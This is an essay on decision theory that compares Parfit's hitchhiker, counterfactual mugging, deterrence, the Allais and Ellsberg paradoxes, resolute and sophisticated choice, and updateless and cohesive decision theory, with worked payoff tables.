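If the hitchhiker's driver is never wrong about who will pay, someone who wouldn't pay never gets a lift. Describing a hitchhiker who gets home and then refuses to pay therefore contradicts the assumption about the driver. The same goes for describing an agent in transparent Newcomb who sees the million and takes both boxes, if the predictor is never wrong.

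Counterfactual mugging contains no such contradiction, because the agent's policy affects neither the coin nor whether Omega asks for the $100 after tails.

The contradiction in refusing to pay a perfect driver doesn't give the hitchhiker a reason to pay. Nobody gets home and then refuses, so if she is home, she will pay, but this only predicts what she will do. A causal decision theorist could add that, with a perfect driver, no follower of CDT ever gets home, so following it never leads to a bad choice there. The harm comes earlier, when the driver leaves CDT's followers in the desert. The argument from contradiction also fails if the driver is fallible. If he is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred of those who would refuse gets home anyway and can keep the $1,000 without contradicting anything. It would be odd if the hitchhiker should pay a perfect driver but refuse one who errs once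 in a hundred cases. If she should pay both, the contradiction can't be the reason.

A better argument for paying is that the policy benefits the hitchhiker. If the driver predicts perfectly, a policy of paying is certain to leave her $999,000 better off than a policy of refusing. By the time she pays, she is home and can see what she gained. After tails, the agent in counterfactual mugging can see only that its policy is about to cost it $100. Those who would pay do better than those who would refuse among stranded hitchhikers, but worse among people whose coin has landed tails.

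This weakens Barnett's case for paying in counterfactual mugging. He admits that he sees no compelling argument for paying in that case alone, and argues from the hitchhiker case instead. He considers it a virtue for an agent to ignore later observations when evaluating its policy, because such an agent can make promises that people believe.

But the hitchhiker case supports a narrower rule equally well: ignore an observation only if your own policy affects how likely it is. Whether the hitchhiker gets home depends on whether she would pay, so under this rule she ignores the fact that she is home, and pays. The coin doesn't depend on anyone's policy, so an agent following the same rule takes into account that it landed tails, and refuses to pay Omega. Paying the driver therefore doesn't commit anyone to paying Omega, and Barnett needs a further reason to treat the coin like the rescue.

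Some of the arguments for paying the driver also apply to paying Omega. In both cases, the policy of paying has the higher expected utility under the prior, and an agent that could sign a binding contract to pay beforehand would want to. Someone who pays the driver for either of these reasons has the same reason to pay Omega, but someone who pays because the policy saved her life does not.

### A card game with an ordinary opponent

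The problem can arise without Omega. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game with the same structure and two ordinary players. Alice randomly draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

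Bob's losses give him a reason to be honest. If he really believes with probability q that the card is high, his expected loss from stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Alice wants Bob to think that her card is low. They play only once, and Bob sits in the next room, where he can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. He can't change the second term, and he makes the first term zero by stating p = q.

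Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result she can get. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she always hides her card, he states ½ and she loses 25¢. Showing it therefore looks better, but if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and state 1.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
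|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show a low card, hide a high one | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide a low card, show a high one | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show the card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |

Always hiding the card costs Alice half as much as any of the other policies. Showing a low card only some of the time doesn't improve on this. If she shows it with probability r and Bob knows this, her expected loss is 1 / (2(2 − r)) dollars, which rises from 25¢ when r is 0 to 50¢ when r is 1. Bob's stated probability averages ½ over the two cards whatever she does. Because her loss is the square of the probability he states, she loses less when he states ½ every time than when he states 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

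Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. When Alice draws a low card, she gives up 25¢ by hiding it. The same policy would have saved her 75¢ if she had drawn a high card, but she knows she didn't. Since she draws the card at random, she can show or hide it without contradicting the description of the game, just as the agent can pay or refuse after tails.

Bob still has to know what Alice herself would do. If he relied only on how people usually play, her choice would not affect what he believed about a hidden card, and she might as well show a low one. Suppose he forms a firm view of whether she always hides her card or shows the low ones, and is right with probability a. Always hiding then costs her 1 − 0.75a dollars on average, while showing low cards costs 0.125 + 0.375a. Hiding is better if a exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. This is much higher than the 50.5%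 accuracy Omega needs, but an old friend might be able to predict her that well.

Bob is trying to state an accurate probability, whereas two-boxers complain that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards odd behaviour. Alice's policy determines what Bob can learn from a hidden card. A press officer who denies every false rumour is in the same position as Alice, since her silence then confirms the true ones. To keep any secret, she has to decline to comment even when a denial would be true and convenient.

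### Threats that have already failed

A policy of carrying out threats can also be valuable because of what the agent would do in a situation it hopes never to face. Suppose a country announces that it will answer any attack with a counterstrike, which would harm the country further. Peace is worth 0 to it, an unanswered attack −100, and an answered one −150. The enemy attacks only if it expects no counterstrike, and it correctly predicts whether the country would retaliate with probability p. A policy of retaliating is worth (1 − p) × (−150), and a policy of not retaliating is worth p × (−100), so retaliating is the better policy if p exceeds 0.6. At p = 0.9, the two policies are worth −15 and −90 respectively.

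Now suppose the enemy misjudges the country and attacks, and no other enemy is watching. Retaliating would lower the country's payoff from −100 to −150, and it is too late to deter this attack. The benefit of the policy was peace, which the country no longer has.

Deterrence resembles counterfactual mugging, but the country's policy affects how likely an attack is, whereas no policy affects Omega's coin. If the enemy predicts the country's response with 90% accuracy, a country that would retaliate has a 10% chance of being attacked, and one that wouldn't has a 90% chance. If the enemy predicted perfectly, a country that would retaliate would never be attacked, so it could never be in a position to retaliate. In the hitchhiker's case, a perfect judge of character instead makes it impossible for her to reach home and then refuse to pay. The empty-box rule is like the country's case, because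 with a perfect predictor an agent could never see an empty box and leave the thousand.

Failed deterrence also makes the narrower rule about observations harder to accept. The country's policy affects whether an attack comes, so under the rule the country should ignore the attack it has just observed and carry out its threat. The rule had seemed to let an agent pay the driver without ever having to give something up for nothing. Anyone who wants to pay the driver but spare the enemy needs a different rule, perhaps that an agent should keep to a policy only when it has actually received the benefit.

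The toxin puzzle also grew out of work on deterrence. In 1978, Kavka wrote about conditional intentions, such as the intention to retaliate if attacked. If such a threat works, nobody has to carry it out. The intention to drink the toxin, however, is unconditional, so an agent who succeeds in forming it still faces the prospect of drinking the toxin.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave another example in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A government would prefer people not to build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, its best course is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People who understand this build there because they expect to be protected.

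Suppose, for illustration, that the houses are worth 20 to their owners, the dams would cost taxpayers 50, and floods would do 80 of damage without them. An empty plain is worth 0 to society, houses with dams are worth 20 − 50 = −30, and houses without dams are worth 20 − 80 = −60. Once the houses are built, a government that minimises the loss builds the dams. The owners then gain 20, so they were right to build. If they had been certain that the government would never build dams, they would not have built the houses, because they would have expected to lose 60.

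Refusing to build the dams is the government's version of retaliation. If people build on the plain despite the policy, refusing leaves society worse off by another 30 and can't remove the houses. The predictors are house-buyers who know what governments tend to do. But a real government has many flood plains and wants future buyers to believe it, so it may have ordinary good reasons to refuse this time. It can also simply ban building there. The example shows how easily the best policy and the best act can differ, but it challenges theories that favour the best act less than a single request from Omega does.

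The last column of the table below gives the act, if any, that would contradict the description of the case if everyone's predictions were perfect.

| Case | What the agent knows when it acts | Unrealised outcome | Does the policy's benefit fall in the actual branch? | Contradictory act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | The box holds $1,000,000 | An empty box | Yes | Taking both boxes |
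| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is safe at home | Being left in the desert | Yes | Refusing to pay |
| Toxin puzzle | The million is in the bank | No payment | Yes | None, since he may change his mind |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | Heads, with a $10,000 prize | No | None |
| Card game | The card is low | A high card, with 75¢ saved | No | None |
| Failed deterrence | The enemy has attacked | Peace | No | Retaliating |
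| Flood plain | The houses are there | An empty plain | No | Refusing to build the dams |

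## Unrealised risks in the economic theory of choice

In each case so far, someone (Omega, the driver, Bob or the enemy) responds to what the agent would do. Economists have debated the same question using ordinary lotteries that run in stages, where nobody responds to the agent in this way. After the first stage, the agent must decide whether the prizes and risks that are now past should affect what it does next.

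### What Hammond's principle demands

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision made in stages. Its chance nodes mark random events, its choice nodes mark the agent's choices, and every path through the tree ends in a consequence. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, the economist Peter Hammond (1988) built a theory of rational choice on the idea that only consequences should explain what an agent does. In a tree, this means that a choice at a node may depend only on what can still happen from there, so the agent should choose as it would if the tree had started at that node. This is the consequentialism that conflicted with the commuter's best policy.

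Hammond thinks the requirement hardly needs defending. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1991) calls it almost tautological, because an agent at a node faces only the rest of the tree, and a different instruction from an earlier stage carries no force there. (His own labels differ slightly. He calls this rule "consistency", and keeps "consequentialism" for the rule that two trees offering the same possible consequences should lead to the same choices, however the stages are arranged.)

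The principle matters to economists because it supports the independence axiom, the most disputed assumption of expected utility theory. Write p, q and r for lotteries and α for a probability above zero. The axiom says that

p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r

where αp + (1 − α)r is a lottery that gives the agent p with probability α and r otherwise. Mixing the same r into both options, at the same odds, should never change which one the agent prefers.

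Suppose an agent faces a chance node that leads to r with probability 1 − α and otherwise to a choice between p and q. If the agent obeys consequentialism, it ignores r once it reaches the choice, so it takes p if it prefers p to q. If it is also dynamically consistent, it must have preferred the plan of taking p before the chance node was resolved. That plan yields the mixture αp + (1 − α)r, while the plan of taking q yields αq + (1 − α)r. The agent must therefore rank the two mixtures in the same order as p and q, whatever r is.

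The last step assumes that the agent ranks plans by the overall probability they give each outcome, and doesn't care when it learns the results of chance events. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), call this assumption reduction. Someone who rejects independence therefore has to reject consequentialism, dynamic consistency or reduction.

Independence alone doesn't imply expected utility. Hammond describes an agent that always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of one favourite consequence, however small the difference, and considers the other consequences only to break ties. This agent satisfies independence, but no utility function can represent its preferences. Hammond excludes such agents by adding an axiom that choices should not jump abruptly as probabilities vary, and expected utility then follows.

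### The Allais choices as a tree

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people seem to violate independence. Both fit into a single tree. With probability 0.89 the agent gets an amount x, and the tree ends. With probability 0.11 it reaches a node where it chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

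Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, the agent's plans have the following overall odds:

| Value of x | Plan to take the certain $1 million | Plan to gamble | What many people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | The certain million |
| Nothing | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing | The gamble |

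For an agent that maximises expected utility, the first plan beats the second by

0.11 × u($1 million) − 0.10 × u($5 million) − 0.01 × u($0)

The term 0.89 × u(x) appears in the value of both plans and cancels out. An expected utility maximiser can prefer either plan, but it must prefer the same one in both rows.

Bradley and Stefánsson mention two reasons to prefer different options in the two rows. The first is that someone who gambled and got nothing would regret it if they could have been sure of a million, which can happen only in the top row. The second is the appeal of removing a risk altogether. In both rows gambling adds one percentage point to the chance of getting nothing, but going from 0% to 1% may seem much worse than going from 89% to 90%.

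Suppose the agent has reached the choice node. It knows that it did not get x, and its options are the same in both trees. But the common preferences give it a plan to take the million if x would have been $1 million and to gamble if x would have been nothing, so the plan depends on an outcome the agent knows did not occur. If the agent instead considers only what can still happen, it makes the same choice whatever x was, and so departs from its plan in one of the two trees.

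Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle about unknown odds has the same structure. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but if a green ball also wins the prize under either bet, they would rather bet on black. The prize for green corresponds to x. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the two situations are identical, but it planned a different bet for each.

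### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Suppose that x is nothing and that the agent has the common preferences. At the outset, it prefers the plan of gambling. Suppose also that it would take the certain million at the node if it considered only what lay ahead. Its behaviour then depends on how it handles this conflict.

A naive agent (Bradley and Stefánsson say "myopic") chooses whatever looks best at each moment, without considering what it will want later. It plans to gamble but takes the million when it reaches the node.

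A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. It knows it will take the million at the node, so it doesn't count gambling as a real option. It settles for an 11% chance of $1 million, although it would have preferred a 10% chance of $5 million.

A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out. It gambles at the node, even though an agent with the same tastes that started there would take the million.

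If x is $1 million, all three agents plan to take the certain million at the node and do so. An agent that would gamble if it looked only ahead faces the conflict in this tree instead. If it is resolute, it takes the certain million because x, which it did not receive, was also $1 million.

A naive agent can lose money through trades it willingly accepts. Suppose x is nothing and the agent starts with an arrangement that pays it the certain million if it reaches the node. A broker offers to replace the million with the gamble for a fee of $100, and the agent accepts because it prefers the new odds. If it reaches the node, the broker offers to change the gamble back into the million for another $100, and the agent accepts again. It is then back to its original arrangement but $200 poorer. If it never reaches the node, it has paid $100 and receives nothing.

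The sophisticated agent declines the first trade because it knows it would later reverse that trade. No broker can exploit it this way, but it can't carry out the plan it prefers. If it ranks plans by their overall odds, it would even pay to choose without learning whether it had escaped the 89% chance of nothing. The resolute agent makes the first trade and declines the second, so it pays one fee and gets the odds it wanted.

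Edward McClennen defends resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*, he argues that Hammond's appeal to consequences works much like four conditions that McClennen himself formulates. One of them, separability, requires the agent to choose at each node as if the tree began there, and a resolute agent violates it. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists instead think rationality requires sophistication.

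An obvious objection to the resolute agent is that it acts against its own preferences at the node. Mark Machina defends similar behaviour but avoids this objection, because he denies that the agent's preferences at the node are the ones it would have if the decision had started there.

### Risks that the agent has already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, illustrates his view with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. This already violates independence, since a mixture of two equally good outcomes should be exactly as good as each of them. (The economist Peter Diamond had used a similar case in 1967 to criticise utilitarian theories that leave out fairness.)

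Before the toss, Benjamin gets his mother to confirm in writing that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. He loses, and as his mother is about to hand Abigail the treat, he produces the statement and demands another toss. Consequentialism seems to support him, because the options are the same as they were before the first toss, and she preferred tossing then. But she tells him that he has had his chance, and most parents would agree with her.

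Machina thinks the mother is being reasonable, because the risk Benjamin ran still matters after he has lost. Machina compares a risk the agent has borne to something it has consumed. Someone deciding what to have for dinner may care what they had for lunch, and nobody thinks they should ignore it.

His rule for later choices follows from this. At the node in the Allais tree, the agent should prefer lottery p to lottery q if, at the outset, it preferred an 89% chance of x with an 11% chance of p to an 89% chance of x with an 11% chance of q. An agent following this rule always wants to carry out its original plan, so it needs no special resolve and the broker can't extract a second fee.

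The rule can make a choice depend on choices the agent never gets to make. Suppose x is a prize of $1 million that the agent may accept or decline. If it would have accepted, it plans to take the certain million at the other node, and if it would have declined, it plans to gamble there. So when it reaches that node, it has to work out whether it would have accepted the prize in a branch that it knows did not occur. This makes Machina's agents similar to the commuter, whose breakfast in one branch depended on his umbrella in the other. Peter Wakker discusses the problem in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*

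The mother's case is easier than Nesov's in one respect, because she loses nothing by keeping to the toss. She is equally happy for either child to have the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a version where keeping to the toss does involve a loss. An official can give a good to one person, or toss a coin between two others, in which case the winner gets slightly less. She prefers to toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed, she could do slightly more good by giving the whole amount to the person who wasn't in the draw. Bradley and Stefánsson think she should still give it to the winner, because a chance of the good was itself a benefit to the people in the draw, and going back on the result would take that benefit away from them.

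They also explain why a second toss for Benjamin would be unfair, though it looks fair to someone who ignores the first. If he gets a second toss whenever he loses the first, his overall chance of the treat is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abigail's is only ¼.

But Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this reasoning helps the Allais agent. If it prefers the certain million because it wants to avoid risk or regret, it can still avoid both at the node, whatever x was. They conclude that this agent should take the million in both trees and should plan to from the start. Its plan can then differ from its preference between the equivalent one-stage lotteries, because it knows it will be able to secure the million after the draw. It keeps consequentialism and dynamic consistency and gives up reduction. They treat Ellsberg's case in the same way. Before the draw, the chance of red is exactly one third. After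 the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the chance could be anything from one third to certainty, so someone who dislikes unknown odds has a good reason to reconsider.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, but an agent could also have Allais's preferences for reasons closer to the mother's.

Past risks can matter to a choice only if the agent's reasons for its plan refer to them. An agent that cared about having had a fair chance at a fortune, for instance, would have a reason to consider that past chance at the node.

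### Putting the past into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility reply that the table of outcomes leaves out the fairness of the procedure. "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her", and the mother prefers the former. Once the table includes this difference, she no longer violates independence when she tosses the coin. She doesn't violate consequentialism when she refuses to toss again either, because a second toss would lead to a different and less fair outcome.

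Hammond welcomes this move. He thinks that anything relevant to a decision belongs in the description of its consequences, including rights, who performed an act, and even whether the agent honoured an earlier resolution. He admits that widening the consequences far enough turns consequentialism into a tautology. In his view, the principle has definite content only once we have fixed which consequences count, and he would rather argue about which ones should count than about the principle itself.

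This concession could leave the axiom with nothing to rule out. In the Allais tree, we could distinguish "$1 million after missing another million" from "$1 million after escaping with nothing", and do the same for $5 million and $0. The agent can then attach a different utility to each version, and neither the common preferences nor any other pattern of choice would violate the axiom. If we may always add the history to the outcome, no behaviour at a node can count as a failure to ignore the past.

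The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This lets the mother distinguish a fair allocation from an unfair one. But we then need to know whether it is rational to care about a missed million, which the axiom was supposed to help us decide.

### How people choose in trees

Experiments can show whether people look back, but not whether it is rational to do so. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Of 95 people, 80% took the certain sum. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This reversal, known as the common ratio effect, violates independence, as Allais's choices do.

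Kahneman and Tversky then split the second problem into stages. The game had a 75% chance of ending with nothing. Otherwise the player would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and had to choose which before the game began. The overall odds were the same as before, but 78% of 141 people now chose the 3,000. They chose only once, so they can't have been inconsistent over time. They ranked the same odds differently when they saw the stages, which Bradley and Stefánsson think an agent may do.

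Real payments make such experiments harder to design. If each person makes several choices and the experimenter pays for one at random, the whole session is itself a decision tree, and the results are hard to interpret without assuming how people choose in trees. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used real money without making any such assumption. They separated the effect into four principles, each of which links two versions of the problem:

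| Principle | What should make no difference |
|---|---|
| Separability | Whether the agent has come through an earlier risk before choosing |
| Timing independence | Whether it chooses after that risk or commits itself beforehand |
| Frame independence | Whether it sees its options as plans in a tree or as complete two-stage lotteries |
| Reduction | Whether a lottery has two stages or one stage with the same overall odds |

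Someone who satisfies all four principles can't show the common ratio effect. Cubitt and colleagues found that people violate one of them, timing independence, which most theories of dynamic choice include. The choices people commit to before a risk differ from those they make after coming through it.

Machina defends agents who violate separability by letting a past risk affect their choice. In *Are bygones bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) tested whether people choose this way by giving three groups different histories before the same choice, and found no evidence that the history made a difference. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Post and colleagues (2008) found that contestants on the game show *Deal or No Deal* take different risks depending on their earlier luck, but contestants with different histories rarely face the same remaining choice.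 On the whole, the experiments with money suggest that people stop considering a risk once it is over, even when their earlier plans took it into account.

People also look ahead when the choice concerns fairness, but they don't all behave like Machina's mother. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) describes a lottery in which someone assigns ten tickets between two households. People tend to give all ten to household B, which makes each household's chance of the prize 50%. They then learn that one of those ten tickets has won, and may reassign them. Most split them equally. In effect they give household A a second toss, which raises its overall chance to 75%, the same as Benjamin's.

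Andreoni and colleagues tested whether these people were simply failing to stick to their plans by looking at whether they wanted to commit themselves in advance, and what they chose when they planned for each result separately. The answers strongly supported a different explanation, that people were consistent over time but cared about more than final outcomes. So people who reject consequentialism don't always keep to the original draw, and whether they do depends on what they think fairness requires at each stage.

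People's preferences in choices like Allais's remain poorly understood. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) counted well over ten alternatives to expected utility. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) varied the odds and prizes in such choices and found regularities that none of the prominent models can explain. It would be unwise to base a theory of rational policies on the assumption that everyone has the preferences Allais described.

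### Preferences that link branches, and predictors that do

In the Allais tree, the two branches are linked only by the way the agent values them together. The agent either gets x or reaches the node, and what it would do at the node has no effect on x. If the agent had ordinary expected utility preferences, the link would disappear, because the value of a plan would again separate by branch, as it did for the commuter before the café owner appeared.

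In counterfactual mugging, the link between the branches comes from Omega's payment rule rather than the agent's preferences. What Omega pays on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Nesov's agent can value every dollar equally and have no interest in fairness, regret or risks it has run. If Omega paid everyone the $10,000 on heads, refusing to pay on tails would no longer conflict with the agent's best policy.

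This difference limits what Hammond's argument can show about Omega. His trees have a fixed consequence at the end of each path and fixed probabilities at each chance node. Nesov's game doesn't fit into such a tree, because the path through heads ends in either $10,000 or nothing, depending on the agent's choice on a different path. We can repair the tree by having the agent choose its policy before the toss. If it maximises expected utility, it will choose to pay. But the repaired tree has no node at which Omega asks for the money, so the theorem doesn't settle what the agent should do when Omega asks.

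An agent that pays Omega therefore needn't violate independence, and the charge against the Allais agent doesn't apply to it. Someone can still insist that the agent should consider only outcomes that remain possible. However, an expected utility maximiser that follows this rule can carry out its best plan in Hammond's trees but not in Nesov's game.

Machina's defence doesn't apply to Nesov's problem either. The mother in Machina's example refuses a second toss because she cares about the first one. An agent that cares only about money has no such reason to hand over $100. We could describe the loss as "$100 paid in keeping with a good policy" and give it a higher utility, but that would describe an agent that enjoys keeping to its policies, and Nesov asked about an agent that cares only about money.

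A resolute agent carries out its plan regardless of what made the plan best, so resolute choice applies whatever links the branches. If the agent had agreed to Omega's terms before the toss, it would pay. But Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it has no earlier plan to carry out.

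## Updateless decision theory and related theories

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should pay Omega even if it had never thought about such offers and so had made no plan to pay. When Omega asks for the $100, the agent works out which policy was best according to its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for an agent who is asked.

The agent pays only if it keeps giving weight to the heads branch after seeing tails and treats Omega's prediction as dependent on its own choice. Neither condition is enough alone. A CDT agent refuses even if it forgets how the coin landed, and a TDT agent refuses because it stops giving weight to heads once it has seen tails.

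### Dai's first version

Wei Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* from the standpoint of a computer program, S, that has access to its own source code and must choose its output. S receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output Y. Dai wanted to know what would follow if S returned Y on X rather than another output.

Some consequences are easy to trace, as when another program calls S as a subroutine with input X, receives Y and continues. Dai also counts logical consequences. A program may never call S but contain different code that always gives the same answer as S, or perhaps only the first bit of that answer, so how the program runs still varies with what S returns. Omega's model of the agent could be code of this kind, so the prediction can vary with the agent's choice.

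Dai treats the physical universe as one large program with S running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the programs that might be its world, each with a weight from its prior.
2. For each output it could return on X, it works out how every program on the list would run.
3. It multiplies the utility of each run by that program's weight and adds up the results.
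4. It returns the output with the highest total.

The second step usually calls for more mathematics than any agent can do exactly. Dai therefore assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities instead, and leaves open how it would work. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E consists of one complete history for each program, and the sum covers every such E. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if S returns Y on X. In the simplest case, U(E) is the sum of the agent's utilities for the separate histories, each multiplied by its weight, so U includes the prior.

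An agent that updated on X would delete every world in which it doesn't receive X, then rescale the weights of the rest. Dai leaves this step out. Omitting it often makes no difference, because a world where nothing depends on what S returns on X adds the same amount to the value of every option, and so doesn't affect their ranking. Most possibilities that people rule out in daily life are like that. The heads world in counterfactual mugging is different, because what Omega pays there depends on how S would answer a request made after tails.

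### From single outputs to whole policies

This first version, which Dai later named UDT1, picks one output at a time. In February 2010 he published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, based on a game for two copies of an agent. One copy has the number 1 and the other has the number 2, and each sees only its own number. Each chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Suppose they earn a total of $20 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, and each cares only about the total.

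The solution is for one copy to choose A and the other B, but UDT1 doesn't reliably find it. Copy 1 has to work out what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A. If it assumes that copy 2 always matches it, each option earns nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 always does the opposite, each option earns $20. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose either letter whatever copy 1 does, each option is worth $10. The options tie in every case, and copy 2 faces the same ties. Both copies run the same code, so if that code settles ties in favour of the first option, both choose A and earn nothing.

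Each copy would make the right choice if we gave UDT1 a mathematical intuition on which copy 1 is certain to choose A and copy 2 is certain to choose B. But whoever wrote that intuition would already have solved the game, so the solution would not come from UDT1.

Under the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent compares whole policies. In McAllister's notation the rule becomes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

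where f is a policy that assigns an output to every possible input, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs run as in E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total. It then looks up its actual input X and returns f*(X). In the game with numbered copies, it has four policies to compare:

| Output for number 1 | Output for number 2 | Total earned |
|---|---|---|
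| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies still tie, but now the tie is harmless. The calculation of f* doesn't use the input, so both copies perform the same calculation and pick the same row. If they pick the second row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

An agent can fail to coordinate with itself even when nobody has copied it. Suppose a host tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and lets it name either $10 or $20. He pays that sum only if he correctly predicts that the agent would have named the same sum after the other result. If a UDT1 agent thinks it would have named $20 with probability r, naming $20 is worth 20r dollars and naming $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so it names $10 when r is below ⅓. An agent whose r is that low after either result will always name $10, which confirms its expectation, and will keep earning $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares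 always naming $20 with always naming $10, and chooses always naming $20.

The correction makes the calculation much longer. With k acts and n possible observations, UDT1 compares only k outputs once an observation arrives, while UDT1.1 compares kⁿ policies. Two acts and ten observations give 1,024 policies, and two acts and a hundred observations give more than 10³⁰. Dai's inputs contain the agent's entire memory, so there are far more possible inputs. Even a ten-bit memory allows 1,024 inputs, and the number of policies for two acts then has 309 digits.

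Much of this work is unnecessary when each observation contributes separately to a policy's value, as it did for the commuter before the café owner made her offer. The agent can then choose the best act for each observation separately. With two acts and a hundred observations, it evaluates 200 pairs. Dai had already said that he used a brute-force search in UDT1 to keep the description simple, and that a real system should use something cleverer.

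### What the agent does with its observation

In Nesov's story the agent has a choice only after tails, so there is only one observation to consider, and the agent should pay under both versions of UDT. To see how the whole table is used, suppose that Omega also announces the result and asks for $100 after heads, but the answer affects nothing else. Omega still predicts only what the agent would do after tails, and it is right 99% of the time.

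For a policy of paying only on tails, the mathematical intuition gives a probability of 0.99 to the agent losing $100 in the tails world and receiving $10,000 in the heads world. It gives the remaining 0.01 to the agent losing $100 in the tails world and receiving nothing in the heads world. Each world has a weight of ½, so the four policies are worth:

| Policy | From tails | From heads | Expected value by the prior |
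|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only on tails | −$50 | +$4,950 | $4,900 |
| Pay on both | −$50 | +$4,900 | $4,850 |
| Never pay | $0 | +$50 | $50 |
| Pay only on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is to pay Omega $100 only on tails. To follow it, the agent has to notice which result Omega announced.

An updateless agent therefore still uses its observations, because it needs them to know which entry of the chosen policy applies. The forum post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says that updating on being in the tails world "doesn't affect anything", but this is true only of the comparison between policies, where both worlds keep their weight of ½.

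*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example in which an updateless agent behaves as if it updated. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one by one without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The agent aims to maximise its expected total score.

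A policy in this game assigns a probability to every sequence of colours the agent might have seen so far. Suppose it assigns q to having seen a single red ball. By the prior, the chance of drawing red and then red is ½ × 4/9 = 4/18, and the chance of drawing red and then white is ½ × 5/9 = 5/18. The entry q therefore adds

4/18 × log q + 5/18 × log(1 − q)

to the value of the policy. This is highest when q = 4/9, which is the share of red among the nine balls left and exactly what an agent that updated would state. The same holds for every other sequence, because each entry affects only its own term.

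An agent that really ignored the draws would have to state the same probability every time. Its best choice would be ½, for a total score of −10. In Dai's sample run, the best policy scores about −7.98.

### Cohesive decision theory

Other theories tell agents to follow the best policy too, but they disagree about what a policy is and what depends on it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposes a rule called cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. The rule evaluates comprehensive strategies. Such a strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its utilities and the acts open to it. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy is

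CoEU(strategy) = Σ ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

where w runs over the possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. (It isn't obvious which credences should count as initial.) The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. What it has learned is reflected in its current credences, and these are part of the problem, so Meacham can answer the charge of ignoring evidence in the same way as a defender of UDT.

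Unlike resolute choice, the rule doesn't require willpower, foresight or an earlier commitment, so it applies to Nesov's agent. But whether the agent should pay under the rule depends on how the colon in the formula is interpreted, which Meacham deliberately leaves open. In the evidential version, ic(w : strategy) is the probability of w given that the agent follows the strategy. A strategy of paying is evidence that Omega predicted payment, so the agent pays. In the causal version, the agent considers only what its strategy would cause. If Omega made its prediction before the agent existed, no strategy can influence it, so paying loses an average of $50 under the prior and gains nothing.

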